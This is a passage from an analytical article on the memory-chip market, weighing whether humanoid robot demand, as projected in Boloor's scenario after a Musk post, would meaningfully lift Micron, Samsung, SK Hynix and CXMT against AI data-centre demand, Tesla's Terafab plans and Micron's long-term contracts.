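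Market shares give a rough idea of how the companies might divide the sales. Samsung had 39% of the whole DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026. The same share of the $18.2 billion in yearly sales in Boloor's scenario, with 96 GB per robot, would be about $7 billion. SK Hynix's share of LPDDR is probably smaller than its share of all DRAM, because it was using more than half of its DRAM wafers for HBM at the start of the year. If Micron supplied every robot, the $18.2 billion would be about 7% of its yearly revenue at the rate it currently expects.

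### CXMT and Tesla's own factory

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, which might favour CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. TLDR (2026), a technology newsletter, reported in August that the foreign computer makers HP, Asus and Acer had begun using CXMT's DRAM in some budget laptops because of the shortage. For a memory maker, a small humanoid for shows or teaching, with perhaps 16 GB of memory, is much like a budget laptop.

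However, robot makers don't always choose their own memory. A Chinese company that buys a Jetson computer gets the DRAM that Nvidia put on it. CXMT's best opportunity is therefore with companies that design their own computers, as Xpeng does, or use Chinese processors. It isn't clear whether any humanoid contains CXMT memory yet. CXMT would also gain more if Chinese companies keep their lead than if Tesla builds 10 million robots a year.

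Tesla could eventually compete with its own suppliers through Terafab, Musk's chipmaking venture. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron, SanDisk, and SK hynix Investors Should Fear One Thing* (June 2026) puts the potential investment at up to $122 billion. It argues that investors have priced memory shares as if memory will stay scarce, and that Terafab could eventually end that scarcity. It predicts this will take many years because equipment deliveries are slow, skilled workers are scarce and chip manufacturing is complex.

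TechInsights says Terafab could get memory by working with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, or by developing the technology itself. A partnership would bring the chosen company a large customer, but if Terafab succeeded in making its own memory, all three could lose much of Tesla's business. The venture aims for volume production by late 2028, and Tesla is unlikely to build 10 million robots a year before then. The largest orders in Boloor's scenario would therefore come just when Tesla might be starting to make its own memory. However, DRAM is very hard to make, and a new producer would probably need years to match the established companies' costs.

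### What analysts said

Two weeks before Musk's post, Lee Soo-rim, an analyst at the Korean broker DS Investment & Securities, made one of the most optimistic arguments for chipmakers. Lee expects memory demand to rise because there will be more robots and each will contain more LPDDR memory, according to the Korea Daily. Lee thinks that if the humanoid industry grows faster, the memory industry could grow steadily instead of going through booms and busts.

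This seems unlikely for a long time, because robots are too small a part of the market. DRAM revenue is running at about $770 billion a year. A 10% fall in prices would cut that by $77 billion, more than four times the value of Boloor's robots with 96 GB each, and past downturns have been much deeper. Growth also doesn't prevent busts, since phones and cloud computing both became huge markets for memory and chipmakers still built too many factories.

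The investment bank UBS had made a similar argument in May, saying that AI had changed the structure of the memory market. Tolomia (2026), in *Micron stock surges after UBS more than triples its price target*, reports that UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri raised his target for Micron's share price from $535 to $1,625. Micron's shares reached a record that day. The argument could be wrong if AI spending falls, but it at least rests on demand that already accounts for much of chipmakers' revenue.

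Analysts' doubts about robot memory stem mostly from doubts about the robots themselves. CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (6 December 2026) reports that experts question Musk's plan to base Tesla's growth on humanoids. 快科技 itself calls the assumptions behind Boloor's estimate highly uncertain because Tesla has not yet met its production schedule.

Many forecasters have something to gain from their forecasts. Brokers such as DS Investment & Securities earn money when clients trade shares, and the prospect of a large new market gives clients a reason to buy. Musk benefits from high expectations for robots, but he also buys memory. If his predictions persuade chipmakers to build more factories, Tesla may pay less for memory later.

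There is no good evidence that the post moved share prices. 东方财富网 ended its article about the post by listing rises in US-traded storage and memory shares on 27 October, but did not say that Musk had caused them. Western Digital and Seagate rose the most, but they make hard disks and would gain little from higher demand for DRAM.

### What the accounts show so far

Robots have had almost nothing to do with Micron's recent results. Revenue in the quarter that ended on 3 September was $54.2 billion, 379% more than a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026) attributes the company's 87% gross margin to demand from AI data centres, and reports that Micron expects revenue of $61.5 billion in the next quarter.

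Supplying the memory for every humanoid built in 2026 would barely affect Micron's revenue. Counterpoint's forecast for the year comes to about 1 million gigabytes, worth around $20 million at $19 per gigabyte. At its expected revenue, Micron takes in that much in less than an hour. At the same price, Counterpoint's forecast for 2030 would be worth about $410 million, compared with $18.2 billion for Boloor's robots with 96 GB each.

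Micron's June results have no separate line for robots. The closest unit, which sells memory for cars and embedded devices, had revenue of $4.6 billion, about four times as much as a year earlier. This is weak evidence of demand from robots, because memory prices rose steeply over the same period and the unit's gross margin went from 26% to 79%.

The shortage has spread beyond the AI data centres that may have caused it, and Micron now earns more from nearly every customer as a result. In those June results, the unit for phones and PCs had a gross margin of 87%, the same as one of the data-centre units. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, which covers a different quarter, attributes Micron's revenue growth to higher prices and reports that its PC business was the only one to ship less memory.

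While the shortage lasts, new orders from robot makers would add less to profits than Boloor's total suggests. 鲍 reports that customers have already committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output. When a factory is full, selling memory to a robot maker leaves less for other customers. Robots could still push prices up, but they would add much more to Micron's sales once new factories have room for extra orders.

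Micron is building those factories mainly because it has long-term contracts. According to 鲍, it has signed 26 agreements that oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the memory. The agreements are worth about $150 billion in future revenue, and some run until 2031. Customers have also committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which is more than the whole industry would earn in a year from Boloor's robots with 96 GB each.

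These contracts may do more than robots to protect Micron from the next downturn, as long as its customers can pay. Tesla's allocation could be one of them, but so far Micron has described robots only as a source of growth towards the end of the decade. 董 notes that robots don't contribute measurably to Micron's accounts. The company's next results, for the quarter that ended in early December, will be its first since Musk's post, and 董 expects investors to look for signs of how much cars and early humanoids contribute.
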